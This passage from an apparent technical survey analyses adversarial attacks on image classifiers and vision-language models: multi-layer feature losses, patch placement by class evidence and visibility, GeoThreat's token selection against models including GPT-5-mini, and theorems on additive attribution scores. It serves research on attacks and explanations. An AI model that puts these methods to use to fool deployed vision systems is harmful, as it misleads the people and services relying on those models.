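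A sum is the simplest of these, but it depends on the scale of each loss. Suppose the loss at one layer has a gradient of norm 10 with respect to the pixels, the loss at another has a gradient of norm 0.1, and the two gradients are at right angles. Their sum points only 0.6° away from the first gradient. If the entries of both gradients behave like random numbers, adding the second layer reverses the gradient's sign at about 0.3% of the pixel values, or roughly 480 out of 150,528, so it would barely change an attack that uses only the sign.

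Dividing each gradient by its own norm before adding them keeps the larger one from dominating the sum. The sum then lies at 45° to both, and adding the second layer's gradient reverses about a quarter of the signs. The momentum update also divides by the size of the gradient, but only after the sum, when the smaller gradient has already lost its influence.

Equal influence is not always desirable, though. A layer's gradient can be small because the layer has little effect on the attack's goal, and normalising it would then mostly amplify noise. Setting each layer's importance weights to the same length, as FIA's constant C does, only partly equalises the gradients, which can still differ greatly if one layer's features respond to the pixels more strongly than another's.

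### Counting the same evidence twice

Maps from different layers also overlap. For example, suppose a network has two early features, e₁ = 0.6 and e₂ = 0.4. The next layer copies them as o₁ and o₂, and the output is o₁ + o₂ = 1. With a baseline of zero, the attributions are 0.6 and 0.4 at both layers. Completeness holds at each layer because all the information passes through both. Adding the attributions from both layers gives 2, although the output rose by only 1.

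Halving the scores would restore the total, but the overlap would remain. An attacker who ranks all four features together and removes the top two would choose e₁ and o₁. This lowers the output by only 0.6, since removing e₁ already removes o₁. Removing e₁ and e₂ would lower it by 1. For the same reason, two layers that highlight the same region do not provide independent evidence that it matters.

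FIA's features overlap between layers in the same way, although its weights are not complete attributions and so have no fixed total to exceed. This repetition can be useful in an attack's loss. A change that lowers e₁ counts twice if it is still visible in o₁ but only once if the next layer filters it out, so the attack favours changes that survive through the network.

### Losses across the network

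The clearest evidence that extra layers help comes from Inkawhich and colleagues. For each layer they use, they train a small classifier that estimates the probability p that the layer's features come from an image of the target class. With x as the clean image and z as the attacked one, the attack maximises

p(target | f(z)) + η · ‖f(z) − f(x)‖₂ / ‖f(x)‖₂

The first part increases the evidence for the target class, and the second, weighted by η, pushes the features away from those of the clean image. Dividing the second part by the norm of the clean features makes it a relative change, so a layer doesn't count more just because its activations are large. The attack averages the whole expression over the layers with equal weights. Another version adds the ordinary classification loss at the output.

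The table gives the percentage of images that the victim model assigned to the target class. Each figure comes from 75,000 ten-step attacks with a budget of 16/255.

| Where the loss applies | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output only, momentum attack | 3.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| One hidden layer | 19.4 | 13.6 | 35.3 |
| Two hidden layers | 28.4 | 22.9 | 38.9 |
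| Five hidden layers | 38.6 | 31.0 | 68.2 |
| One hidden layer and the output | 40.3 | 24.9 | 65.3 |
| Five hidden layers and the output | 57.9 | 43.5 | 77.1 |

The three rows for hidden layers differ only in which layers they use, so the gain across them is due to the extra layers. Inkawhich and colleagues chose the layers for ResNet-50 by testing combinations on DenseNet-121, which may inflate the results in the first column. They reused those layers against VGG-16, and success still more than doubled.

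Which layers are used matters more than how many. For perturbations transferred from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, using one, two and three layers gave rates of 20.4%, 22.3% and 22.2%. Adding a fourth layer nearly doubled the rate to 43.7%, and a fifth added less than a percentage point.

Adding the output loss has opposite effects on targeted and non-targeted success. When transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the one-layer attack's targeted success rose from 19.4% to 40.3% with the added loss, but the share of images with any wrong label fell from 90.3% to 84.4%. Evidence from the end of the network seems to help move an image towards a particular class but make misclassification overall less likely.

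These success rates are now mainly of historical interest, partly because the momentum attack was a weak baseline. In the tests by Zeng and colleagues, the logit attack transferred better from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 than any attack in the table, even though its loss used no hidden layers. The test conditions differed, but a large advantage over the momentum attack does not show that targeted attacks need several layers.

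Later non-targeted attacks combined importance weights with multiple layers. Wu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-Layer Feature Importance Attack Method Based on Iterative Accumulated Gradients*, measured importance by gradients accumulated over iterations and combined the attacks on several middle layers. On defended models, the attack's success rate was 2.6 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method. On normally trained models, its success rate was comparable, but it was more efficient. The 2.6-point gain reflects both the extra layers and the new importance estimate, so it provides little evidence about the effect of either one alone.

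### Stages instead of a sum

In *SMP-Attack*, Yang, Liu and Ming (2025) used two stages instead of a summed loss. Their attack, SMP, takes the first of its ten steps at an early layer and the other nine at a middle layer, with FIA's type of loss in both stages. The early layer is the first layer in VGG and Inception surrogates, and the last layer of the first block in ResNets.

SMP also computes the aggregate gradient differently. FIA masks single pixels, and RPA, an intermediate method, masks square patches of several sizes. SMP masks irregular patches, which it forms by grouping pixels that are close in both position and colour. It varies the weight given to colour, so some patches stay close to squares while others follow the outline of an object. These masks are meant to remove whole parts of the scene and leave the edges of the rest intact.

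*SMP-Attack* reports tests with three surrogates. The table gives mean success rates in percent, excluding the surrogate itself. MFAA is a rival attack that combines middle and deep layers. Each group of victims includes some defended models.

| Surrogate | Victims | FIA | RPA | MFAA | SMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 78.1 | 83.9 | 79.6 | 86.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Transformers | 41.2 | 48.8 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
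| VGG-19 | Convolutional | 92.3 | 93.0 | 95.4 | 95.7 |
| VGG-19 | Transformers | 57.4 | 61.3 | 63.2 | 67.9 |
| Inception-v3 | Convolutional | 58.7 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 68.2 |
| Inception-v3 | Transformers | 31.3 | 35.2 | 40.0 | 40.2 |

RPA differs from FIA only in its masks, which use square patches. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and convolutional victims, this change accounts for 5.8 of the 8.7 points that separate FIA from SMP, and SMP's irregular patches and extra layer together account for the other 2.9. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the square patches account for 3.4 points and the other two changes for 6.1. For some surrogates, then, much of SMP's lead over FIA does not come from its use of two layers.

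SMP's lead over other rivals also varies. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the best competing attack reached 68.1% on convolutional victims, almost matching SMP's 68.2%. On the five defended models, DANAA averaged 55.5% and SMP 51.5%. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, MFAA reached 96.6% and SMP 95.8% when all the attacks also used random resizing and patch-wise noise. Yang and colleagues nevertheless claim that SMP has the highest average in every setting.

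A more direct test of the stages was to add them to FIA, RPA, NAA and a related attack, NEAA, without changing the masks. All four attacks became more effective against undefended, defended and transformer victim models. The average time per image rose from 2.74 to 4.97 seconds for FIA and from 5.15 to 11.25 seconds for SMP, presumably mostly because a second set of importance weights must be computed. Computing time alone probably does not explain the gain. A single-layer attack could use the extra time for more masked copies, but Wang and colleagues found that additional copies soon stop helping.

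Whether the order of the layers matters is less clear. Attacking the layers in stages worked better than summing their losses or alternating between them. However, one layer may have dominated the plain sum. Alternating avoids that problem, but if the attack switches at every step, the early layer gets five steps instead of one. This is probably too many, since even two early steps gave worse results than one. In 20-step runs, five early and fifteen middle steps also did better than the reverse split. Placing the single early step at the end of the attack would show whether its position matters or only its small share of the steps.

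The early step's benefit may also have less to do with textures and edges than its name suggests. Before the ReLU, the first layer's features are a linear function of the pixels. If the attack computes importance there and passes the gradient of its loss back to the pixels, it gets exactly the logit's pixel gradient, averaged over the masked copies. One step at the first layer is then one step of an output attack with a smoothed gradient, so part of the benefit could come from combining an output attack with a feature-level one. The equivalence is only approximate if the attack uses the features after the ReLU, and it holds less well for ResNets, where the early layer is deeper.

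Steps at a deep layer made SMP worse, which Yang and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the surrogate. This fits the earlier result that the output loss lowered non-targeted success. But the early step does not cause the same harm, even if it does follow a smoothed output gradient. Averaging over masked copies may remove some of what is specific to the surrogate, and a single step leaves little time to overfit.

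### Placing a patch by class evidence and visibility

Other attacks combine criteria rather than layers. An adversarial patch changes one small area of an image, with no fixed limit on how much the pixels there can change, so its location matters. Regions that are important to the classifier are good targets, but people tend to look at them too. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) chooses the location by weighing importance to the classifier against human attention.

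Class evidence comes from Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer, computed for the image's correct class. Visibility comes from local contrast, because people notice changes less in textured areas. The attack measures how much the pixels vary horizontally and vertically and uses the smaller of the two. A vertical or horizontal edge varies in only one direction, so it counts as a bad hiding place. The score of a location is

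G = Σ J / V, with V = 1 / (σ + λ)

where the sum covers all pixels under the patch, J is the Grad-CAM value, V is visibility, σ is the contrast and λ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by V is the same as multiplying by the contrast, so each pixel needs both class evidence and texture to score well. An example with three regions shows how this differs from adding the criteria:

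| Region | Class evidence | Contrast | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth part of the object | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| Textured part of the object | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| Textured background | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.09 |

The sum ranks the textured part of the object last, while the product ranks it first, because in a sum a very high value on one criterion makes up for a low value on the other. The product also reduces the scale problem, since doubling all the contrast values does not change the order of the regions.

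The patch covers 84 × 84 pixels, or 14% of the image. With full access to the victim model, the attack caused each of four networks to classify 99.1% to 99.6% of 1,000 ImageNet images as toasters. In a study, 28 participants picked out the attacked image in 4.2% of pairs, compared with 94.5% for an ordinary iterative attack confined to a patch.

The success rate is no evidence for the placement rule, because older attacks with plainly visible patches reached similar rates. Invisibility is a better measure, but Dutta and Zhang attribute most of it to their update rule, which changes a pixel's three colour channels by the same amount to preserve its base colour and makes larger changes where contrast is high. Replacing this rule with a standard optimiser made the patch much easier to see. The patch's location can account for at most the rest of the invisibility, and Grad-CAM determines that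 location only roughly, since on a ResNet-50 the patch is less than three grid cells wide.

The same experiments show a weakness of Grad-CAM as a guide to what drives a decision. On attacked images, where the patch had changed the label, the map's most important location lay outside the patch 53.7% of the time for ResNet-50 and 81.3% of the time for the largest transformer. A later section compares attacks on important regions with attacks that deliberately perturb regions of low importance.

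### Choosing image patches by attention and response to a target

*GeoThreat* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) combines layers and criteria in the same map. It attacks vision-language models, which answer questions about images, so that they describe a satellite photograph as if it were a different target image. The surrogates are five CLIP image encoders, transformers trained to match pictures with captions.

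A vision transformer represents each image patch as a token, a list of numbers, and adds a class token that collects a summary of the whole image. In every layer, an attention matrix gives the shares in which each token draws on all the others. A token also keeps its own previous content through a direct connection. Attention rollout accounts for both by adding the identity matrix to the attention matrix and rescaling each row to sum to one. It then multiplies the resulting matrices from the last layer to the first:

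R = R_L · … · R₂ · R₁

The class token's row of R contains the patch scores. Suppose a model has two layers, and in the second the class token takes 0.5 of its content from itself, 0.4 from token 1 and 0.1 from token 2. The second layer alone would rank patch 1 first. But in the first layer, token 1 took half of its content from patch 1 and half from patch 2, while the class token and token 2 took nothing from other tokens. Across both layers, patch 1 scores 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and patch 2 scores 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.3, which reverses the ranking.

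Multiplying attention matrices across layers avoids the double counting that comes from adding complete maps. Each route from a patch to the class token counts once, so the class token's row sums to one however many layers the network has. But attention weights only give the proportions in which tokens mix, not what the tokens pass on or how the layers between attention steps transform it.

Rollout also does not depend on the target. Fu and colleagues argue that it marks the patches that matter to the current interpretation, while a targeted attack needs patches that can move the image towards a new interpretation. They therefore multiply every attention value by its gradient, which measures how much a stronger link would increase the similarity between the class tokens of the attacked image and the target image. They discard links with a negative gradient and use the remaining products in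 place of attention in the rollout.

If the gradients are small, each layer's matrix is close to the identity. Multiplying two such matrices roughly adds their differences from the identity, just as 1.01 × 1.02 is almost the same as 1 + 0.01 + 0.02. Routes through several tokens then contribute little, and the product is nearly a sum over layers, dominated by those with large gradients.

The five encoders divide the image into different numbers of patches, so GeoThreat enlarges each map to the size of the image and averages the five. The scale problem may return here, because one encoder has 49 patches and three have 256. If every class token gives its patches the same total share, the average score per patch is about five times higher in the 49-patch map than in the 256-patch maps, so the 49-patch map has the most influence on the average. Rescaling each map to the same mean would prevent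 this.

The attack selects the highest-scoring half of the tokens and pulls them towards matching tokens of the target image, while also pulling the class token towards that of the target. To test the selection, Fu and colleagues varied only how they chose the tokens and attacked 500 images with a perturbation budget of 16/255. An attack succeeded if a language model judged the victim model's captions of the attacked image and the target image similar enough. The table gives success rates in percent for LLaVA-1.5, the satellite-image model TeoChat and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

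| Choice of tokens | LLaVA-1.5 | TeoChat | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 66.6 | 67.2 | 45.4 |
| Attention rollout | 67.2 | 68.4 | 45.6 |
| Gradient | 67.8 | 69.8 | 49.6 |
| Attention and gradient | 73.2 | 70.8 | 50.0 |

Attention alone barely improves on a random choice, with a gain of one image out of 500 on GPT-5-mini. Combining attention with the gradient clearly helps on LLaVA-1.5, where it scores 5.4 points higher than the gradient alone. The gains on the other two models are only 1.0 and 0.4 points, or five images and two, and could easily be due to chance.

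Most of GeoThreat's advantage over other attacks must come from something other than the importance map. On LLaVA-1.5, the best rival reached 47.2%. GeoThreat with randomly chosen tokens beats that by 19.4 points, and the importance map adds another 6.6. On GPT-5-mini, the random version leads by 15.8 points and the map adds 4.6. The loss on the class token alone, which involves no patch selection, reached 61.8% on LLaVA-1.5 and 42.2% on GPT-5-mini, well above the best rival in both cases.

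## What one additive score per feature cannot express

An attack that ranks or weights features by an importance map treats the map's scores as additive. Their sum can be badly wrong even when each score is correct by its definition, and no method of computing the scores removes all of the error.

### Additivity and the Shapley value

A function F of d features is additive if it splits into a constant and one term per feature:

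F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d)

Each term of an additive function depends on only one feature, though it may be nonlinear in that feature. Resetting feature i to its baseline value bᵢ therefore lowers the output by fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(bᵢ), regardless of the other features' values, and the effects of several resets add up exactly. This difference is the only correct score for feature i.

When features interact, the effect of resetting one depends on which others the attacker has already reset. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, handles this by averaging. Start from the baseline, switch the features to their actual values one at a time in a random order, and record how much the output rises when feature i's turn comes. The average rise over all orders is the Shapley value of feature i. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box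 Models*, give the usual formula, in which F(S) is the output when only the features in the set S have their actual values:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, the fraction is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one and 1/3 for the set of two. In every order, the rises add up to the total change from baseline to input, so Shapley values satisfy completeness. SHAP, a popular family of methods for estimating Shapley values, usually fills in missing features with values from other data instead of a single baseline.

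### Three functions with the same scores

For a two-feature input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), the product, mean and maximum of the features all have the same Shapley values.

| Function | Output with neither, one or both features present | Shapley values | Fall after removing one feature | Fall after removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 0, 1/2, 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
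| Maximum | 0, 1, 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

The first feature added contributes 0 to the product and 1 to the maximum, and the second does the reverse. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a score of 1/2 for both functions, so the scores no longer show this difference.

Suppose the label holds as long as the output stays above 0.4, and the attacker can change only one feature. In all three cases, the scores predict that the output will fall to 0.5. For the product, changing either feature brings the output to 0 and flips the label. For the mean, the prediction is right, so the attack fails. For the maximum, the change has no effect because the other feature alone keeps the output at 1.

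No other scores would solve the problem. For the product, each score would have to be 1 to match the effect of removing one feature, but the two would have to sum to 1 to match the effect of removing both. For the maximum, each score would have to be 0, but the two would still have to sum to 1.

*INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) uses an equivalent form of the Shapley value that shows why the product and the maximum get the same scores. It splits the output into the separate effects of features and the interactions between them, then divides each interaction equally among the features involved. Measured from the baseline, the product has separate effects of 0 and an interaction of +1, so each feature gets 0 + 1/2 = 1/2. The maximum has separate effects of 1 and an interaction of −1, so each feature gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The signs of the interactions reverse for an attacker who starts at the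 input and removes features.

A saliency map distinguishes the product from the mean, because each feature's gradient at (1, 1) is 1 for the product and 1/2 for the mean. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value don't distinguish them, because both methods give each feature 1/2 for either function.

Interactions can also make the ranking misleading, and the ranking matters more to a sparse attack than the size of the scores. Suppose the output is the product of ten features plus 0.2 times an eleventh, and all of them equal 1. With a baseline of zero, the Shapley value is 0.1 for each of the ten and 0.2 for the eleventh. An attacker who sets the top-ranked feature to zero lowers the output by 0.2, but zeroing any of the other ten would lower it by 1. Redundant features can instead be ranked too high. If the output is max(x₁, x₂) + 0.4x₃, the first two features score 0.5 each and the third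 scores 0.4, but setting a single feature to zero lowers the output only if it is the third.

### Several additive explanations of one function

The converse problem is that one function can have many additive explanations. For any number c,

x₁x₂ = c·x₁ + c·x₂ − c² + (x₁ − c)(x₂ − c)

Dropping the last term leaves an additive approximation in which both features have the weight c. This approximation is accurate near the baseline when c = 0, so that neither feature matters, and near the input when c = 1. The Shapley values correspond to c = 1/2. Tan and colleagues write that effects can move freely between the separate terms and the interactions without changing the prediction, and that each explanation method divides them differently.

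Correlated features create the same ambiguity even in an additive model. If two neighbouring pixels have the same value in every training image, then 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ fit the data equally well, but an attacker who changes only the first pixel changes their outputs by different amounts.

Tan and colleagues cite a practical case from Orlenko and Moore (2021), who compared importance measures, including SHAP, on simulated genetic data in which some genes affected the outcome only in combination with others. The measures identified the genes with the largest independent effects but gave different results for the genes involved in interactions. The ranking of features that work together may therefore depend on the choice of method, so agreement between several importance maps is more reassuring for features that work alone.

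Tan and colleagues found that explanations with explicit interactions tended to be more accurate than additive ones, but that machine-learning practitioners made better use of the additive ones. That is a good reason to show people additive scores, but it doesn't justify using them in an attack, where no one needs to read the scores.

### How large the error becomes

You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts Models*, measured how far additive scores must go wrong. Let αᵢ be the score of feature i. The deletion error for a set S is the gap between the real effect of setting those features to zero and the sum of their scores:

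| F(x) − F(x without S) − Σ_{i in S} αᵢ |

The insertion error makes the same comparison for adding the features in S to an all-zero input. For a linear model, some set of scores makes both errors zero. For other functions, You and colleagues add up the errors over all 2^d subsets of the d features and look for the scores that make the total smallest. No method that gives each feature one score can have a smaller total error.

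They studied two functions of features that are either 0 or 1. One is the product of all the features. The other splits the features into three equal groups and adds the product of all features in the first and second groups to the product of all features in the second and third. They proved that a linear programme gives a lower bound on the total error for a given number of features, and they computed this bound for 2 to 20 features. Exponential growth beyond 20 features is a conjecture based on curves they fitted to these values, although their introduction presents it as proven.

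| Quantity | Fitted or exact growth | Factor per added feature |
|---|---|---|
| Total insertion error, two products | e^(0.198d) | 1.22 |
| Total deletion error, one product | e^(0.665d) | 1.94 |
| Number of subsets | e^(0.693d) | 2 |

The total insertion error grows exponentially with the number of features, but the number of subsets grows faster, so the average error per subset falls quickly. With 18 features it is about 0.0005, on outputs that range from 0 to 2. Giving every feature a score of zero is enough to achieve this. The only errors then come from subsets that contain all the features of at least one product, and they total 128 over 262,144 subsets. We can learn little about additive scores from a test on which all-zero scores do so well.

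The deletion error is more serious. Removing any feature brings the product from 1 to 0, so the scores in every non-empty subset should sum to 1. All the features play the same role, so one can give each the same score a without loss. The total error is then

Σₖ C(d, k) · |1 − k·a|, for k = 1 to d

where C(d, k) is the number of subsets of size k. For an even number of features, the minimum lies at a = 2/d and equals C(d, d/2) − 1. With 20 features that is 184,755, very close to the fitted curve. The growth is therefore exponential in this case whatever one thinks of the fit, but the average error per subset still falls, roughly as 0.8/√d. It is 0.18 with 20 features.

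That average is a poor guide to sparse attacks. Most subsets contain about half of the features, and the best scores are tuned to those. When one feature out of 20 is removed, they predict a fall of 0.1, but the actual fall is 1. The Shapley value of 1/20 predicts an even smaller fall, and its average error over all subsets is about 0.5. For the same product, the total insertion error can be as low as 1, because the output stays at 0 until the last feature is added. So an evaluation that adds features to a blank image can miss the errors that matter to an attacker who starts from the full image.

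### Additive models of real data

Real networks might depend on interactions much less than the products of twenty features used in proofs. Enouen and Liu prove that SHAP values are enough to answer every question about a class of models if and only if the models contain no interactions. They treat removed features as unknown and draw their values from what usually accompanies the remaining features, so correlations between features also count as interactions. To check for interactions in practice, they propose training an additive model on the same data as the network. If it matches the network's accuracy, one can generally trust SHAP.

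The table gives their results. For bike demand the figure is an error, so lower is better. The others are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Additive model | With some interactions | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bike demand | 17.4 | 6.23 | 6.59 |
| Tree species on a plot of land | 72.4 | 82.2 | 80.4 |
| Bird species in photographs | 33.2 | 46.8 | 65.0 |
| Bird family in photographs | 53.7 | 66.8 | 81.8 |

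On the two tabular datasets, the additive model needs only a few interactions to outperform the network. Demand for bikes, for example, depends on the hour differently on workdays and weekends. On photographs, the additive model sums separate contributions from image patches and loses nearly half of the network's accuracy at identifying species. Letting it use blocks of 3 × 3 patches recovers less than half of the gap, and blocks of 2 × 2 do almost as well, at 45.8%. The ResNet-50 therefore seems to use interactions over longer distances or among more patches.

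Enouen and Liu take the gap as strong evidence that SHAP oversimplifies the network, though they admit that a better additive architecture might narrow it. The test is also stricter than explaining one image requires, because the additive model must use the same function for a patch in every image, while Shapley values can change from one image to the next. The gap shows that interactions matter for recognising birds, but not how wrong the scores are for any particular photograph.

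### When attributions do no better than guessing

Additive scores can fail even for a single feature, where interactions are not the issue. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that many attributions can fail to indicate whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. An attacker would use this information to decide whether to brighten or darken a pixel.

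The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. "Linear" here means only that, when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score the method would give to that feature's function alone. Together, the two conditions fix feature i's score in any additive model at fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(bᵢ). SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions. Saliency maps and the averaged gradients that FIA and NAA use as weights are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them.

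The class of possible models must also be rich enough to include models that behave in any of the ways under consideration near the input and are piecewise linear further away. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition. The baseline must lie outside the range of changes in question. For a black baseline and changes of up to 16/255, this excludes pixels that are already almost black.

The user then has to decide between two possible behaviours, such as "rises with this feature" and "falls with this feature", from the scores alone. Let s be the user's worst success rate over all models with the first behaviour, and t the worst rate over all models with the second. The theorem's conclusion is

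s + t ≤ 1

Ignoring the scores and tossing a coin gives 1/2 + 1/2, so in this worst-case sense the scores don't help. The theorem extends to groups of features.

The proof relies on being able to change a model far from the input. The three models below each take one pixel and are linear between the listed values. The pixel is 0.5 in the image and black in the baseline, and the attacker can move it by 0.1.

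| Model | Output at 0 | At 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.3 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

Models A and B have the same attribution but opposite slopes at the image. Model C is identical to A within the attacker's reach, yet its attribution has the opposite sign. Moving the far end of the curve can produce any attribution without changing the model's behaviour near the image. An attack that steps against the attribution to lower the output, as TAIG does, would move in the right direction on model A and the wrong direction on B and C.

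### Small but finite changes

Bilodeau and colleagues name two exceptions. One is a linear model, where the scores reveal the weights. The other is an infinitesimal change, but this helps only the gradient. They prove that for small enough changes, the gradient perfectly separates features that matter from those that don't, while complete and linear methods remain no better than guessing. The baseline still affects those methods' scores, however small the attacker's step is.

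For gradients, how small a change must be to be safe depends on the model. The proposition, as printed, uses one size of change for all the models in the class, which cannot work for a rich class. For example, a flat function and the parabola K(t − x)² both have a gradient of zero at x, but for any fixed change in t, a large enough K makes the parabola's output change by an arbitrarily large amount.

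A full perturbation of 16/255 probably falls outside the exception. Fast-gradient images had already left their original linear region, and sparse attacks change pixels by their full range. The exception also covers only one feature at a time. Suppose the output is the product of 1,000 pixels, each with value 1, and the attack darkens each by 0.06. The gradient predicts a fall of 60, but the output can fall by at most 1. A single step of an iterative attack is much smaller, so it is more likely to fall within the exception, but it also changes all the pixels at once.

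### Worst cases and trained networks

Under the theorem, a method fails if it fails on a single model in the class, and one objection is that training might never produce such a model. Bilodeau and colleagues first answer with a result about averages. They consider the models a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They claim that if the average of xⁿ over the baselines lies between 1/2 and 1, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope for at least a quarter of these models.

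This condition is not sufficient. With n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.8, the average is 0.64, yet the signs disagree for only 2% of the models. If the baseline is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability, the signs disagree for 31%. Attributions can fail on average in simple models, but how often they fail depends heavily on the baseline.

The experiments on trained networks are better evidence. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images (handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10). They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded whether raising it gave a higher average output than lowering it, and whether the output varied more than usual. Then they tried to predict both results from the importance scores.

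SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. On some tabular tasks, three local methods did much better: plain gradients, gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input, and LIME, which fits a linear model to outputs near the input. The objection fails on these tasks because ordinary training produced networks on which the complete methods performed badly and simpler ones did not. Results were similar for changes between 1% and 50% of the range, which includes the usual attack budget of about 6%.

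On images, all the methods, including the gradient, were close to guessing, so the image tests don't show that completeness is the cause. These results also seem to conflict with the success of gradient attacks, which fool a known network nearly every time. The sampling probably explains part of the conflict. The researchers tested ten randomly chosen pixels per image and weighted them equally, while an attack adds up small advantages over thousands of pixels and gains most from the sensitive ones. Many of the sampled pixels may have had almost no effect. With even smaller changes, some outputs did not change within the computer's numerical precision.

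The theorem also doesn't limit transfer to another model, because it concerns what can be inferred from attributions about the model they come from. TAIG's perturbations transferred well even though its directions often differed from the surrogate's gradient.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly. To detect whether one feature matters, one can try n random values and look for a change in the output. If the output never changes faster than L per unit, the chance of detecting a change of ε within a distance δ is

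1 − (1 − 2ε / (L·δ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five tries give a 92% chance. For ten features that may interact, the estimated number of tries is about 20,000, and it grows exponentially with the number of features. An attacker can query the surrogate freely, so checking a few proposed changes is easy, but checking every combination of pixels is infeasible. The sparse search that accepted a swap only if the true loss improved gained much of its strength from that check.

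### Why a steady map cannot always give a usable direction

That theorem depends on completeness. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, make no assumption about how a method computes its scores, but ask that it be robust and recourse sensitive. A method is robust if its scores change continuously with the input, so that nearly identical images get nearly identical maps. It is recourse sensitive if its scores point in the direction of a change of at most δ that would alter the decision as desired, whenever such a change exists.

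The second requirement is lenient because it allows any direction that works, allows scores of any length, and places no constraint on the scores where no change within reach would help. Even so, for any reasonable definition of the desired change, there is a continuous model for which no method meets both requirements.

Suppose the aim is to raise f(x) = x² by at least 0.5 by moving x by at most 1, with the sign of the score giving the direction. Moving left by 1 changes the output by 1 − 2x, which is enough if x is at most 0.25. Moving right by 1 is enough if x is at least −0.25. The score must therefore be negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25. Between these points either sign works, but zero does not, because it gives no direction. A continuous score must pass through zero somewhere in this interval, so no continuous score works for every x.

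Smoothing the gradient doesn't avoid this. The gradient of x², averaged over symmetric noise, is still 2x, which is zero at x = 0, where a step in either direction increases x² equally. An aggregate gradient could likewise give a weight near zero to a feature that an attack could usefully push either way, because the two effects cancel across the altered copies.

Integrated gradients vary continuously too, so they must sometimes give the wrong direction. For f(x) = exp(−x²) with the baseline at the peak, the attribution is negative on both sides because the output is always lower than at the baseline. An attack that steps against the attribution to lower the output therefore always moves right. This lowers the output if the input is right of the peak, but raises it if the input is left of the peak, unless the step is large enough to leave the input farther from the peak than it started.

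The theorem of Fokkema and colleagues covers more methods than that of Bilodeau and colleagues, but its conclusion is weaker. It guarantees a failure only at some input of some model, while the other theorem applies at any input that meets its conditions. Even so, adding a single squared feature to a linear model is enough to cause such a failure.

Both properties are also possible in some cases. If the inputs with the desired label form a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, the nearest such input is unique and moves continuously with the original. In a linear classifier with several classes, each class has a convex region, so a targeted attack can have a steady map that always points the right way. A non-targeted attack can aim for any point outside the correct class's region, and those points generally don't form a convex region. An image in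 the middle of the correct class's region may be equally close to two wrong labels, and a slight change to the image can then switch which label the shortest route leads to.

An attacker working on one image can tolerate such a jump because either route works. Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving a set of directions instead of one, which makes continuity easier to achieve. The maximal variant of JSMA already chooses among several options similarly.

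## Interactions and groups as alternatives to additive scores

If one score per feature cannot express how features combine, one can instead measure how strongly pairs of features interact, or score whole groups. One theory also uses interaction to explain transfer, holding that a perturbation transfers better to other models when its parts do not depend on each other.

### Pairwise interaction

For two features, the pairwise interaction is the effect of switching on both minus the sum of their separate effects:

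I = F(1, 1) − F(1, 0) − F(0, 1) + F(0, 0)

The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2 for the product, the mean and the maximum alike, but the interaction tells the three functions apart.

| Function | F(1, 1) | F(1, 0) | F(0, 1) | F(0, 0) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In *How does this interaction affect me?*, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) picture the four outputs as heights above the corners of a rectangle. The interaction is zero exactly when a plane passes through all four points.

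With more features, the interaction of i and j depends on which others are present. The usual definition averages over every set S that leaves out both:

Iᵢⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · [ F(S ∪ {i, j}) − F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S ∪ {j}) + F(S) ]

This equals the change in feature i's Shapley value when j goes from always absent to always present.

For small changes, the interaction appears in the second-order Taylor expansion:

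F(x + δ) ≈ F(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ δᵢHᵢⱼδⱼ

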